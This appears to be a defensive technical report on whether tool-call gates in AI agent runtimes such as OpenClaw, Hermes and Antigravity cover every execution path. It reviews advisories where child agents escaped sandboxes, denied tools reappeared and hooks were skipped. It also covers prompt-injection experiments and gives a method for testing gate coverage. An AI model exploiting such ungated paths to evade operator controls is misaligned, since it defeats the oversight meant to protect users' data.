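A connected MCP server can also send requests to Hermes. During a tool call, it can request information from the user, such as which snapshot to delete. Hermes shows the question through its approval prompts, but `/yolo` doesn't answer it, because the server needs information, not permission. By default, the user has five minutes to respond.

An MCP server can also request text from Hermes's model, which MCP calls sampling. Hermes allows this by default, with a limit of ten requests a minute and five rounds of tool use. Nous Research shows how to turn sampling off for an untrusted server, which is the cautious choice because the request's content comes from the server.

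An experimental feature also lets a server start new runs. The agent can subscribe to an event, such as a new email, with instructions for what to do each time it occurs. Hermes asks a person to approve every subscription, even with `/yolo` on, and shows them the full instructions and where the results will go. After approval, each event starts an unattended run with the restricted tools that Hermes gives to webhooks. One approved tool call can thus create an execution path that stays open after the conversation ends and brings in text from outside.

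## What vulnerability records show about missed paths

OpenClaw's documents describe checks for typed requests, scheduled jobs, child agents and new tools, but security advisories show that several released versions lacked some of these checks. Each advisory lists a flaw, the affected versions and the version that fixes it. Many flaws also have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An advisory for a patched flaw is good evidence that a path lacked a check, because the developers accepted the report and changed the code.

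The table lists ten such flaws in OpenClaw, whose version numbers begin with the year and month. The severity scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Two versions of CVSS are in use, and their scores aren't directly comparable.

| Path | Flaw | Missing check | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | CVE-2026-32051 | Owner-only rule during agent runs | Before 2026.3.1 | 2026.3.1 | 8.7 (CVSS 4.0) |
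| Gateway | CVE-2026-28473 | Sender's permission to approve by chat command | Before 2026.2.2 | 2026.2.2 | 8.1 (CVSS 3.1) |
| Gateway (replies) | CVE-2026-25475 | Limit on the local files a reply can attach | Before 2026.1.30 | 2026.1.30 | 6.5 (CVSS 3.1) |
| Scheduled job | CVE-2026-62202 | Caller's tool restrictions in isolated jobs | From 2026.6.1, before 2026.6.9 | 2026.6.9 | 7.7 (CVSS 4.0) |
| Scheduled job | CVE-2026-44999 | "Untrusted" label on a job's output | Before 2026.4.20 | 2026.4.20 | 6.3 (CVSS 4.0) |
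| Delegation | CVE-2026-32048 | Parent's sandbox for a child | Before 2026.3.1 | 2026.3.1 | 7.7 (CVSS 4.0) |
| Delegation | CVE-2026-32915 | Limit on which runs a child can control | Before 2026.3.11 | 2026.3.11 | 9.3 (CVSS 4.0) |
| Delegation | CVE-2026-44997 | Parent's limits for children started through ACP | Before 2026.4.22 | 2026.4.22 | 2.3 (CVSS 4.0) |
| Late-added tool | CVE-2026-44998 | Tool policy for bundled MCP and LSP tools | Before 2026.4.20 | 2026.4.20 | 2.3 (CVSS 4.0) |
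| Skill command | CVE-2026-53845 | `before_tool_call` hook | Before 2026.5.6 | 2026.5.6 | 4.3 (CVSS 3.1) |

### Requests through the gateway

An OpenClaw gateway can give a client a token with limited rights, called scopes. A client with write scope can start agent runs, but only the owner may use the tools that control the gateway and its scheduled jobs. According to OSV's *GHSA-jr6x-2q95-fh2g* (2026), such a client could still reach those tools through an agent. OpenClaw now enforces the owner-only rule consistently during agent runs. OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* (2026), which came a day later, describes incomplete owner-only checks for some direct messages from other users.

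When a client answered an approval request directly, OpenClaw checked that the client had permission to approve. But according to GCVE's *GHSA-MQPW-46FH-299H* (2026), the `/approve` chat command reached the same function through a privileged internal client, so OpenClaw checked the internal client's rights instead of the sender's. OpenClaw fixed the flaw by requiring the client that sends the command to have the approval permission or administrator rights.

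That repair covered web chat and internal channels. On Discord, operators can list who may approve host commands, but a sender who wasn't on the list could still approve them with a text command. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.28, according to OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq*.

The third gateway flaw affected replies, which reach a chat without a tool call. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25475* (2026) describes a function that validated file references in reply text but accepted any path on the machine, without checking whether the file was in a permitted folder. OpenClaw patched the function in version 2026.1.30 and now checks local attachments against the agent's file-read policy.

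Other delivery routes had similar gaps. OSV's *CVE-2026-42424* (2026) reports that OpenClaw trusted file references in replies shared between channels before version 2026.4.8. From version 2026.4.7 until the fix in 2026.4.15, OpenClaw also didn't enforce the folder limit for files referenced in tool results, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41389* (2026).

### Scheduled jobs

An operator can deny a user the tools for running commands, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-62202* (2026), a less trusted caller could regain them through an isolated scheduled job in some versions from June 2026. OSV gives the fixed version but doesn't describe the new rule, so an operator who depends on the restriction should test it on a real job. The flaw begins with version 2026.6.1, which suggests that an update introduced it on a path that had previously enforced the restriction.

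The other scheduling flaw let outside text pass as trusted, but didn't give anyone a new tool. When a webhook triggered an isolated job, OpenClaw could add the job's output to the main session without marking it as untrusted, so the model received outside text as a trusted system event. OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) says this can strengthen prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in such text. For example, a line claiming that the old backups are safe to delete would have looked like a notice from the runtime. According to the developers' advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, OpenClaw now keeps the untrusted label and forwards it with the event.

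### Delegation

All three delegation flaws let a child agent exceed its parent's limits. In the first, a sandboxed agent could start a child under another agent's configuration, and the child ran without a sandbox if that configuration had it turned off. OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) describes the missing check as sandbox inheritance, and GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) confirms that OpenClaw now enforces sandbox inheritance across agents.

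Sandbox inheritance confines a child only when its parent runs in a sandbox. OpenClaw's security policy, as reproduced in Albert CLI's *moe-reference 1.3.6*, therefore recommends setting `sandbox: "require"` when delegated work must stay confined. OpenClaw then starts the child only if it will run in a sandbox.

In the second flaw, children at the bottom of a delegation tree could send control requests to other runs, and OpenClaw evaluated these requests with the parent's scope instead of the child's. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-32915* (2026), a sandboxed child could therefore redirect or stop its siblings and cause work to run under broader tool rules. Requests should be limited to the child's own session tree, and OpenClaw corrected the check in version 2026.3.11.

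OpenClaw can also start children through ACP (the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to other programs). OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) states that these children didn't inherit a restricted parent's limits on depth, number of children, control of other sessions and choice of agent. OpenClaw already applied such limits to ordinary subagents, so whether they applied depended on which mechanism started the child. Version 2026.4.22 fixes this.

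### Late-added tools and skill commands

The flaw in late-added tools arose because OpenClaw applied the operator's policy to its core tools before adding tools from bundled MCP and LSP sources, which it left unfiltered. (LSP, the Language Server Protocol, is a standard that code editors use to get information about a program.) GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) lists the policies that such a tool could bypass: tool profiles, allow and deny lists, owner-only restrictions, and the policies for sandboxes and subagents. Even if an operator had configured all of them correctly, a denied tool could still have been available to the model. Since version 2026.4.20, the policy should also cover bundled tools.

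The flaw in OpenClaw's skill commands is the simplest example of a missed path. A skill command could reach a tool by a route that didn't run the `before_tool_call` hook. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026), other tool entry points did run it. If a plugin used the hook to block backup deletions, it would not have stopped a deletion that took this route. The flaw resembles the one Edwards and colleagues found in Linux, where an old 16-bit call had no hook. OpenClaw fixed the route in version 2026.5.6.

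### Which failures dominate

A gate can fail because the runtime never calls it, because it receives the wrong context, or because the effect changes after the check. In six of the ten cases, the necessary check didn't run:

- the owner-only rule in agent runs;
- the folder limit on attachments;
- sandbox inheritance;
- the limits on ACP children;
- the policy for bundled tools;
- the hook for skill commands.

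Three cases involve wrong context. The chat command carried the internal client's rights, the child's control request carried its parent's scope, and the webhook job's output lost its trust label. The scheduled-job flaw of June 2026 is hard to classify because OSV doesn't list which check failed. None of the ten clearly involves a change between check and use.

The count depends partly on interpretation. If OpenClaw starts a child without considering the parent's sandbox, one could say that the inheritance check is missing or that an existing check lacks the parent's context. Counting both inheritance cases as wrong context would give five cases of wrong context and four missing checks. Databases disagree in the same way about the bundled-tools flaw. GitLab classifies it as missing authorization, while VulnCheck, the security company that assigned most of these CVE numbers, classifies it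 as incorrect authorization in *OpenClaw < 2026.4.20*.

OpenClaw often already had the right rule on another path. The records indicate this in at least five cases, involving the owner-only rule, the approval permission, the limits on children, the tool policy and the hook. The developers needed to apply an existing rule on one more path, so better rules wouldn't have helped. This supports the argument for a single dispatch point, although the skill-command case shows that code can bypass that too.

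The absence of late changes is weaker evidence. Ten cases chosen for their paths can't show how common each kind of failure is, and GitLab lists other OpenClaw flaws in which what was checked didn't match what ran. In one, a confirmation window on the Mac displayed only the beginning of a message but ran all of it. In another, OpenClaw could check one form of a command for approval and execute a different one. The security policy also excludes reports that only show someone replacing an approved program on a trusted machine after the approval, so a real change between check and use may never receive an advisory.

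Hermes also had a missed path. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53869* (2026), it checked where ordinary web requests came from but didn't run that check when a client opened a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions. The affected connections included one to a terminal. The flaw concerns access to the runtime, not the approval of individual tool calls, but the cause is similar, since the developers had attached the check to only one kind of request. Version 0.16.0 fixed the flaw.

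### When one repair isn't enough

Several of OpenClaw's fixes closed one route but left a related one open. Approval by chat command needed another fix for Discord, and attachments needed further fixes for shared replies and tool results. Delegation had another gap after the three in the table. A session started through a bundled MCP route could miss a list of denied commands. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.5.12, according to OffSeq's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf*. An operator who reads an advisory should therefore find and test other routes to the same effect.

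A list of forbidden items can become outdated, as OpenClaw's guard on gateway settings shows. OpenClaw gives the owner's agent a tool for editing these settings, and the guard is meant to stop the model from changing those that only the operator should change. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) describes a first fix, in version 2026.4.20, that protected more settings and covered changes to individual agents and to single entries in a list.

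Version 2026.4.23 repaired the guard again. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), developers maintained the list of protected settings by hand and had not added some of OpenClaw's newer settings. A model under an attacker's influence could have changed how commands run or where credentials go, and the changes could have survived a restart. OpenClaw replaced the list with an allowlist that fails closed. The model can now change only a few settings for prompts, models and mentions, and OpenClaw rejects any other change before it reaches the gateway.

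The new design follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, so it also protects settings that OpenClaw adds later. But the guard covers only changes made through the gateway tool, so the configuration file still needs operating-system protection.

### OpenClaw's trusted-operator model

OpenClaw's developers judge a flaw partly by who they expect to use a gateway. Under the trusted-operator model in their *Security trust model*, each gateway serves one person or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who authenticates to the gateway as an operator is trusted, and everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. A session key selects a conversation but doesn't authorize the user. Users who may be hostile to each other need separate gateways, ideally with separate system accounts or machines.

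Many OpenClaw behaviors that might look like missing checks are intentional. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read and message the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. Host commands also run without approval prompts by default, which OpenClaw doesn't count as a vulnerability on its own. If a guest in a group chat asks the agent to delete backups and it does so with an ordinary tool, the guest has used authority that OpenClaw intends the group to share. OpenClaw bars people who aren't the owner only from owner-only tools and commands.

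The model makes several cases in the table matter less in practice. The owner-only and chat-command flaws matter mainly when an operator gives clients different rights, and GCVE notes that single-operator installations are typically less affected. The bundled-tools flaw requires both a bundled source and a policy that should have excluded its tool. GitLab rates it medium because it bypasses a local policy and doesn't let an outsider take over the gateway. The developers rated the lost trust label low because it didn't directly bypass authentication, tool policy or sandboxing.

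Under the same model, OpenClaw still rated the flaw in the settings guard as high severity, although only the owner can use the tool that the guard protected. It gave the high rating because the language model "is not a trusted principal". Even if the owner is trustworthy, the agent may follow instructions from a malicious web page.

A person who runs OpenClaw alone needs no protection from other operators, but may have denied a deletion tool to guard against the model's mistakes. If a bundled server makes that tool available again, the model can delete the backups even with no hostile person on the gateway. A medium rating is therefore a poor reason for that user to delay the update.

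The model also affects which gaps become public. Under the security policy, a difference in how two execution routes detect risky commands counts as a vulnerability only if it lets someone bypass authentication, approvals, an allowlist or a sandbox. Otherwise, the developers treat it as a possible improvement and may close the report. A command that triggers a warning on one route but not on another may therefore never appear in a vulnerability database. The policy makes sense for handling reports about imperfect warnings, but operators who want the same check on every path have to look for these differences themselves.

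Some routes don't support limited rights. According to the policy, two web interfaces that let other programs use OpenClaw like a standard model service give full operator access to anyone with the gateway's shared secret. OpenClaw wouldn't consider it a flaw that these interfaces don't distinguish write access from administrator access. An operator who wants to limit a client therefore shouldn't give it that secret.

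### Why scores for the same flaw differ

CVSS computes a flaw's score from a set of answers called a vector. The answers cover how an attacker reaches the system, which privileges the attack requires, and how badly it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Two assessors who answer differently get different scores, and CVSS 3.1 and 4.0 also use different questions and calculations.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62202* (2026) scores the scheduled-job flaw 7.7 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.8 under the older version. For the missing sandbox inheritance, the score is higher under the newer version, at 7.7 in OSV's record against 5.8 in GitLab's. But the assessors also disagreed about the harm. OSV's score is based on serious harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and GitLab's on only slight harm to integrity.

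Databases can also list different scores for the same flaw after its vector is updated. NVD's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026), from the US vulnerability database, shows that VulnCheck revised its assessment of the chat-command flaw one day after publishing it. The first version assumed that an attacker needed no privileges and could read confidential data, and the revision changed both assumptions. OSV's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026) has the revised score of 8.1. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026) still had 9.8, a critical score, in May, more than two months after the revision. GCVE's record of the flaw contains two vectors, one requiring high privileges and the other low.

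OSV has two records of the owner-only flaw, both with a score of 8.7, but their vectors differ. The vector from the GitHub advisory requires no privileges and counts only harm to integrity. The vector in OSV's *CVE-2026-32051* (2026) requires low privileges and counts serious harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The second fits the described access better, since the advisory's text refers to authenticated callers.

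Sources also label the severity of the bundled-tools flaw differently. VulnCheck labels it "medium" beside a CVSS 4.0 score of 2.3, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44998* (2026) classes as low. INCIBE also gives a score of 5.4 under the older version of CVSS.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2510* (2026) rates the severity of Hermes's WebSocket flaw at 7.5 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.7 under CVSS 4.0. Both vectors list harm to availability as the only impact, although an attacker could inject commands or read terminal output, according to GitLab's description.

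A score is therefore a poor guide to which gaps in a gate to fix first. The hook-skipping flaw scores only 4.3, but it leaves a whole path ungated for an operator whose entire gate is a plugin on that hook. The scheduled-job flaw scores much higher but doesn't affect an operator who has turned scheduling off. Operators can prioritize better by checking whether the affected path is active, which effects it can reach and whether another control covers those effects.

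### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all these records concern OpenClaw, and they partly reflect how closely people examine it. GitLab lists dozens of other OpenClaw advisories, on subjects from memory exhaustion to forged webhook messages. In its security policy, OpenClaw mentions the volume of AI-generated scanner findings and asks researchers to show a reproducible impact. A project that attracts fewer researchers, or that repairs flaws without publishing them, will have fewer advisories even if its gate is worse. The small number of Hermes cases here therefore doesn't show that Hermes covers its paths better.

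Counting records is also misleading because one flaw can have several. Corgea's *Duplicate Advisory* shows that the lost trust label had a second advisory in GitHub's database, since withdrawn, with its own score of 5.3. Publication dates are also a poor measure of when flaws arose. The timestamps in OSV's *CVE-2026-44998* (2026) and the two neighbouring records show that VulnCheck published its CVE records for the ACP limits, the bundled tools and the trust label within two seconds of one another on 11 May 2026.

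CVE numbers can also arrive late. The advisory for the chat-command flaw appeared on 17 February, and its CVE record followed 16 days later, on 5 March. The gap for the owner-only flaw was 19 days. An operator who watches only for new CVE numbers would have learned of both flaws more than two weeks late, so it is better to follow the project's own announcements.

For most of the flaws, the OSV records also don't identify the version that introduced the problem. They list the flaw as present from the first version, so they can't show how long a path went unguarded or how quickly researchers tend to find such gaps. The records describe what an attacker could do but not how often anyone did it, and they don't include the number of paths that researchers examined and found sound.

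Advisories cover software that fails to enforce its own rules, so they can miss the many risky paths that come from rules working as documented. Hermes's container exemption, for example, needs no advisory because Nous Research describes it as normal behaviour. A path without an advisory may be sound, but it may also be untested, or the developers may have left it open deliberately.

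## What experiments and field probes have measured

Other evidence comes from researchers and users who ran agents and recorded what happened to the agents' tool calls. The researchers mostly attacked an agent that had a gate and counted the harmful calls that got through. The users registered their own hook and noted which calls triggered it.

### How the experimental gates decide

Several of the experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office work. Each test pairs an ordinary user task with a prompt injection attack. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attack achieves its goal by the benchmark's criteria. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and clean utility is that share when there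 is no attack.

The gates get their rules from different sources. In *Progent* (2025), some rules apply to every task, such as permission to use harmless read-only tools. A language model writes further rules for each task and updates them as the work proceeds. *Progent* used GPT-4o both to write and update these rules and as the agent under attack.

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language in which people write the rules themselves. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a payment could trigger a rule that compares the amount with a limit and requires the user to confirm anything above it. The researchers applied rules to agents that run code, act in a physical or simulated environment, or drive cars. A rule only works if the runtime reports its trigger.

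In CaMeL, a system from 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a Python program. A second model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that an interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. Suppose the program lists a backup folder, has the second model pick out the old files and then deletes them. An instruction hidden in a file name can't add a tool call to the program. It might change which files the second model picks, but the interpreter records that the choice came from untrusted data, so a policy can refuse the deletion.

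*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also reports much better security than simpler defences, but with a modest loss of utility.

### Which harmful calls ran

*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into gates and counts successful attacks in two ways. The "reported" rate is AgentDojo's own verdict. The "executed" rate includes only those reported successes in which a malicious call that changes something actually ran. Two agent models, Gemma and Llama, worked under the same rules:

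| Suite and model | Without the gate, reported | With the gate, reported | With the gate, executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, Gemma | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Banking, Llama | 44.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slack, Gemma | 70.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slack, Llama | 59.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

*NOMOS* gives two reasons why the last two columns can differ. First, AgentDojo sometimes counts a call that the gate refused, which is only a scoring problem. Second, the attacker's goal is sometimes to place text in the agent's answer, so there is no tool call to block. Those attacks do succeed, but the executed rate omits them because it covers only tool calls.

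The executed rate also leaves out harm that AgentDojo doesn't flag. In the banking suite, where the rate is zero, some injected payments still went through, diverted to known payees. In the office suite, deletions the attacker ordered ran in nine of Llama's pairs. For an operator who wants to protect backups, those deletions matter more than the zeros in the table.

Flagged attacks ran only in the travel suite, in one pair with Gemma (0.7%) and two with Llama (1.4%). With both models, the gate allowed the same injected calendar event because a compiled rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from. In Llama's other case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The written policy didn't forbid that, so even a perfect translation would have let the email through.

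### What a strict rule costs

*aiAuthZ* (2026) shows that a gate can have drawbacks when the model already resists the attack. It tested two current models on 20 banking pairs per condition. The gate's main rule allowed payments only to a list of known payees. The attacker's account resembled a real payee but wasn't on that list.

No attack succeeded against either model even without the gate, so the gate could not lower the success rate, but it did block seven calls that served the attacker. Clean utility fell from 100% to 80% on both models because the gate blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. This drop implies that there were only about five clean tasks, so its size is very uncertain.

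The finding of zero successes is also uncertain. If an attack worked 10% of the time and the pairs were independent, 20 pairs would still produce no success in about 12% of experiments (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). With one model, two of 20 attacks succeeded against a defence that marks untrusted text in the prompt, and the researchers likewise treat this as a small-sample signal.

In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the test code itself adds the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The model's caution therefore can't help the gate stop the call. The test covered 609 pairs on Claude Haiku 4.5. Even with no gate, some of these attacks failed because the agent didn't yet have the data that the call needed, so the gate may not have stopped every attack that failed while it was on.

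This design is better for measuring a gate because the result depends little on which model the researchers choose. It is less useful for estimating how often attacks would succeed in practice, which also depends on the model's own resistance.

### What a high blocking rate leaves open

The AgentDojo results in *NOMOS*, *aiAuthZ* and *Bounded Agents* all come from a single execution path. In an AgentDojo test, one agent receives a task and works on it with its suite's tools. No timer or finished background process starts the run, the agent doesn't start child agents, and no server adds a tool partway through.

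The researchers also connect the gate to that path themselves. *Bounded Agents* built it into the benchmark's tool execution loop, and *aiAuthZ* inserted it as the component that authorizes tool calls. A high blocking rate is good evidence that the rules can distinguish those attacks from legitimate work when the gate receives the call. The measured rate would be just as high even if the same gate were later installed in a runtime whose scheduler bypassed it. In the formula for missed paths, the researchers set c to 1 and estimate b.

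*AgentSpec* varies the kind of work an agent does rather than what starts the run. Delegation has had more attention. *Progent* includes multi-agent systems in its evaluation, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies CaMeL to an orchestrator agent that works with a database agent. Both agents receive the injected text through tool outputs, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted and keeps it from changing what either agent does next. That protects against one agent passing an attack to another, but it doesn't determine whether a child agent runs in its parent's sandbox. One of the OpenClaw advisories concerned a missing check for this.

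CaMeL has an advantage in coverage because the interpreter that runs the plan also performs the check, so no call in the plan can skip it. The check could still miss a tool that the runtime starts outside the interpreter.

### A hook that ran only on the command line

Google's coding agent, Antigravity, comes as a command-line program, a code editor (the IDE) and a desktop application. Its documentation describes a `PreToolUse` hook, which runs before a tool call and can deny it. In a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Do Antigravity IDE / 2.0 actually execute plugin hooks*, Ryujin describes a plugin hook that should have stopped the agent from installing a particular software package. In the IDE, the agent installed the package every time, even though the plugin's skills and rules had loaded and the hook code ran without errors when Ryujin started it by hand with sample input.

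Ryujin's plugin had an extra entry in its manifest, the file that describes a plugin's contents, so a mistake there was a possible cause. Another user then ran a more careful test without that entry. This user's hook allowed every call and wrote a record of it to a log. The user registered it in the project folder, in the global settings and in a plugin, set it to match every tool, and restarted the applications. The results on a Mac were:

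| Program | Version | Calls that triggered the hook |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line program | 1.1.10 | All |
| IDE | 2.1.1 | None |
| Desktop application | 2.5.0 | None |

The command-line program was the control. It ran the hook from the global registration, which was in place for all three programs, so a broken script or malformed setting can't explain why the other two never called it. When a hook returned a refusal, the command-line program blocked the call. In the IDE, shell commands ran normally with no error message, and a test of the file tools on another day gave the same result.

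The evidence that hooks fail is fairly strong for the IDE, because two users on different operating systems saw it happen in the same version. For the desktop application, the evidence comes from only one user. The second user also mentions some contrary evidence, a July 2026 blog post by Mete Atamel. The post shows hook data that seems to come from the IDE, but it doesn't give a version.

It's unclear whether Google intended this. Documentation inside the applications lists separate file locations for hook data from all three programs, which suggests that hooks should work in each. But the second user, who checked the public changelog, found hook-related fixes only for the command-line program. One reply asked Ryujin for system details, but it's unclear whether the person who wrote it works for Google. The second user asked whether the missing hooks were an undocumented restriction, a feature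 still to come or a deliberate limit, and nobody had answered as of 26 August 2026.

An operator could thus have confirmed on the command line that a rule against deleting backups worked, then opened the same project in the IDE, where the rule did not apply.

### An "enabled" plugin whose hook never ran

The program RTK shortens the output of shell commands so that the model has less text to process. The plugin in *feat: OpenClaw plugin for transparent exec rewriting* (aneym, 2026) uses OpenClaw's `before_tool_call` hook to send shell commands through RTK. The RTK project accepted the plugin in March 2026.

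On 9 May, a user reported in RTK's *OpenClaw plugin not working with OpenClaw v2026.5.7* (2026) that the hook never ran. OpenClaw listed the plugin as enabled, and RTK worked when the user called it directly, but the agent's shell commands didn't go through it. The user suspected that OpenClaw had changed its hook interface, but the documentation for that version still described `before_tool_call`.

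Other reports about the same plugin point to problems with its packaging. RTK's *Openclaw missing extensions error* (2026) reports that in March OpenClaw refused to install the plugin because its package file lacked a required entry. The user with the silent hook got the same error and had copied the files into place by hand. On 5 May, another user reported to RTK (2026) that OpenClaw 2026.5.4 rejected the plugin at startup because it contained only TypeScript source and no compiled JavaScript. Compiling it by hand solved that problem.

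A faulty installation is therefore a more likely cause than an execution path without hooks, though it doesn't explain why OpenClaw listed the plugin as enabled. The user also didn't report testing a second, properly packaged plugin on the same machine, which would have shown whether the fault lay in the runtime or in RTK's plugin. In mid-July, the issue was still open and unassigned. It's in RTK's issue tracker, so OpenClaw's developers may never have seen it.

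Whatever the cause, the "enabled" status in the plugin list is worrying for an operator. RTK's users could notice the failure because command output stayed long, but a gate that never runs gives no such sign.

### Scheduled agents without plugins

The report about OpenClaw's scheduled agents has weaker support. *OpenClaw Plugin Injection Broken for Cron Agents*, a post by zac on a site that runs an OpenClaw marketplace, attributes it to issue 53893 in OpenClaw's tracker. According to the post, version 3.22 began loading plugins in a separate process while the rest of the program started. Agents that answered a user's message had their plugins, because loading had finished by the time anyone wrote. A scheduled or webhook-triggered agent could start before loading finished and run with no plugins and no error message.

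If this is right, a gate built as a plugin would also have been absent from those runs. The post describes the gap as two to eight seconds after startup, but elsewhere claims that background agents load no plugins at all. If the gap is only seconds long, a job that runs every minute could easily hit it after a restart, while a job at 3 a.m. would usually miss it.

According to the post, version 3.23 included a fix that holds back every agent until the plugins are ready. Neither issue 53893 nor such a fix appears in OpenClaw's release notes for 2026.3.23 or 2026.3.24. The issue was also probably opened after the version that supposedly fixed it. GitHub numbers issues in order, and the highest number in the notes is 53106 for 2026.3.23 and 54215 for 2026.3.24. The fault could still have been real, since someone on the older version may have reported it late, but the fix is very unlikely to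 have been a response to that issue.

OpenClaw's notes for 2026.3.28 describe a fix that stops plugin tools from disappearing when parts of the program load plugins differently. That fault is related but has a different cause. The claim about scheduled agents is best treated as unconfirmed, but that path is worth testing, especially just after a restart.

### Checks that nothing calls

Sometimes a developer can find an unused check just by reading the code. The Go agent program mast has a package of permission checks. According to its documentation for version 0.4.0, published on 17 August 2026, nothing in the program calls `CheckBash`, `CheckPath` or `CheckGeneric`.

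This leaves no shell command unguarded, because mast has no shell tool or built-in file tools. Its agents make changes through MCP servers, and a separate write gate covers those changes. When mast classifies a call as a change, the gate refuses it or requires an operator's approval, even in modes that normally approve calls automatically. If mast mistook a deletion for a read, the call would not reach the gate.

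The unused checks could still mislead a later developer. The current developers compile and test them, and such tests can pass because they call the functions directly. Ryujin's hook code worked when run by hand for the same reason. Someone adding a shell tool may find a tested function for checking shell commands and assume the program already uses it.

The documentation used to describe the whole package as unused. Nobody corrected this when the write gate went into service in version 0.3, so readers would have underestimated mast's protection for a time. The mast case needs no outside confirmation, unlike the reports about Antigravity and OpenClaw, because mast's developers documented the unused checks.

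### Why neither kind of test replaces the other

The Antigravity probe used harmless commands and a hook that allowed everything, so it tested whether calls reached the hook but not whether a real gate would have made the right decision. *NOMOS* tested a gate's decisions against many attacks, on a path where the researchers knew the gate would run. A gate could therefore have all the zeros in the *NOMOS* table and still not protect anyone who used the Antigravity IDE.

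Probes also need repeating more often than attack experiments, because any update to the runtime can change a probe's result, while attack results depend on the rules and the model. A successful probe covers only the program, version and tools that the tester tried. For example, the Antigravity command-line program ran the hook for every tool call in the test, but the test didn't include scheduled runs or child agents.

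Field reports also can't show how common missed paths are, because people whose hooks work have little reason to post on a forum. An unconfirmed report may still be correct. OSV records that OpenClaw's skill commands skipped the `before_tool_call` hook, and to a user that flaw would have looked much like RTK's silent plugin.

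## How to test each path

An operator can test whether a hook runs instead of waiting for the developers to answer. The Antigravity probe logged the calls that reached a hook, and a broader version of that test can cover every path. The operator lists the paths, sends the runtime a known tool call on each one, and compares the gate's decision with what happened. This needs a test installation with its own credentials, because any gap the test finds will let a forbidden call run.

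### List the triggers and the places where tools run

The list should contain everything that can start a run and every place in the code where a tool's function executes. A first version can come from the documentation, with gaps filled from the source code or the full set of configuration options.

*Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gate for MCP calls inside an operating system kernel, shows how much a coverage figure depends on this list. The paper's first version claimed that the gate covered all 123 paths. The author later rebuilt the program that lists the paths, and the new program found 59, of which the gate covered 43. The paper withdraws the claim of 100% coverage and discloses six ungated paths on one system interface.

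Tools that the runtime hides from the model belong on the list too. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a hidden tool needs a check where it executes if something can still call it.

### Replace the model with a script

A real model may not output the tool call that a test needs. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) replace the model with a mock, an object that has the same interface but returns responses written by the tester. The runtime handles the mock's tool call as usual. The test is repeatable, runs quickly and incurs no model fees.

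Models may rarely produce the output needed to trigger a fault. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested approval gates in open-source agent frameworks and found that while one tool call waited for approval, another call from the same step could run. Models produced the combination of calls that triggers this fault in at most 14% of cases, depending on the task, whereas a scripted test triggers it every time. In a separate experiment with live models, the second call ran during the wait in 215 of 1,200 runs, which was every run in which the model produced the combination.

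The tester should replace only the model. OpenClaw's *Extending the QA stack* describes a local server that replaces the model provider while scenarios run through a real gateway. Documentation from when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot already lists such a test, `gateway.tool-calling.mock-openai.test.ts`, which runs the real gateway and agent loop. Kohl and colleagues warn that a test that mocks every component reveals little about how the components work together.

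### Record effects with a canary tool

A canary tool is a harmless test tool that records the arguments, time, machine and system account of each execution in a log outside the runtime. The scripted model puts a unique test number in the arguments, so the tester can match log entries without relying on the runtime's identifiers. The machine and account show whether the call ran in a sandbox.

The canary should write its record when a real tool would produce its effect. Khan calls this the commit point, after which the tool can't take the action back. An email tool reaches it when it hands over the email for delivery. A canary that writes its record as soon as it starts would also count calls that the runtime stopped before the commit point.

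The tester needs a canary for each tool source. A plugin, an MCP server and a script can each contain one. For built-in tools, the tester can use the runtime's file-writing tool to write to a folder that a separate program watches. For replies, the tester can use a fake chat server that records what arrives.

The canary usually can't identify who requested a call, but the test program can because it sent the trigger. It can compare that person with the requester in the gate's log. OpenClaw has a test of this kind, which starts a temporary gateway with a mock model and uses the operators' audit command to inspect the identities recorded for each run.

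A hook can run without the information it needs, so counting hook calls isn't enough. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for version 2026.5.16-beta.7 include a fix that preserves the agent, session, run and channel in `before_tool_call` hooks for certain calls in code mode. Before that fix, a gate that depended on the channel could have made the wrong decision even though its hook ran.

### Compare the two logs

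A path passes if every effect matches exactly one earlier "allow" for the same call, arguments and requester, and no refused call has an effect. Each "allow" can account for only one effect.

| Gate's log | Canary's log | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
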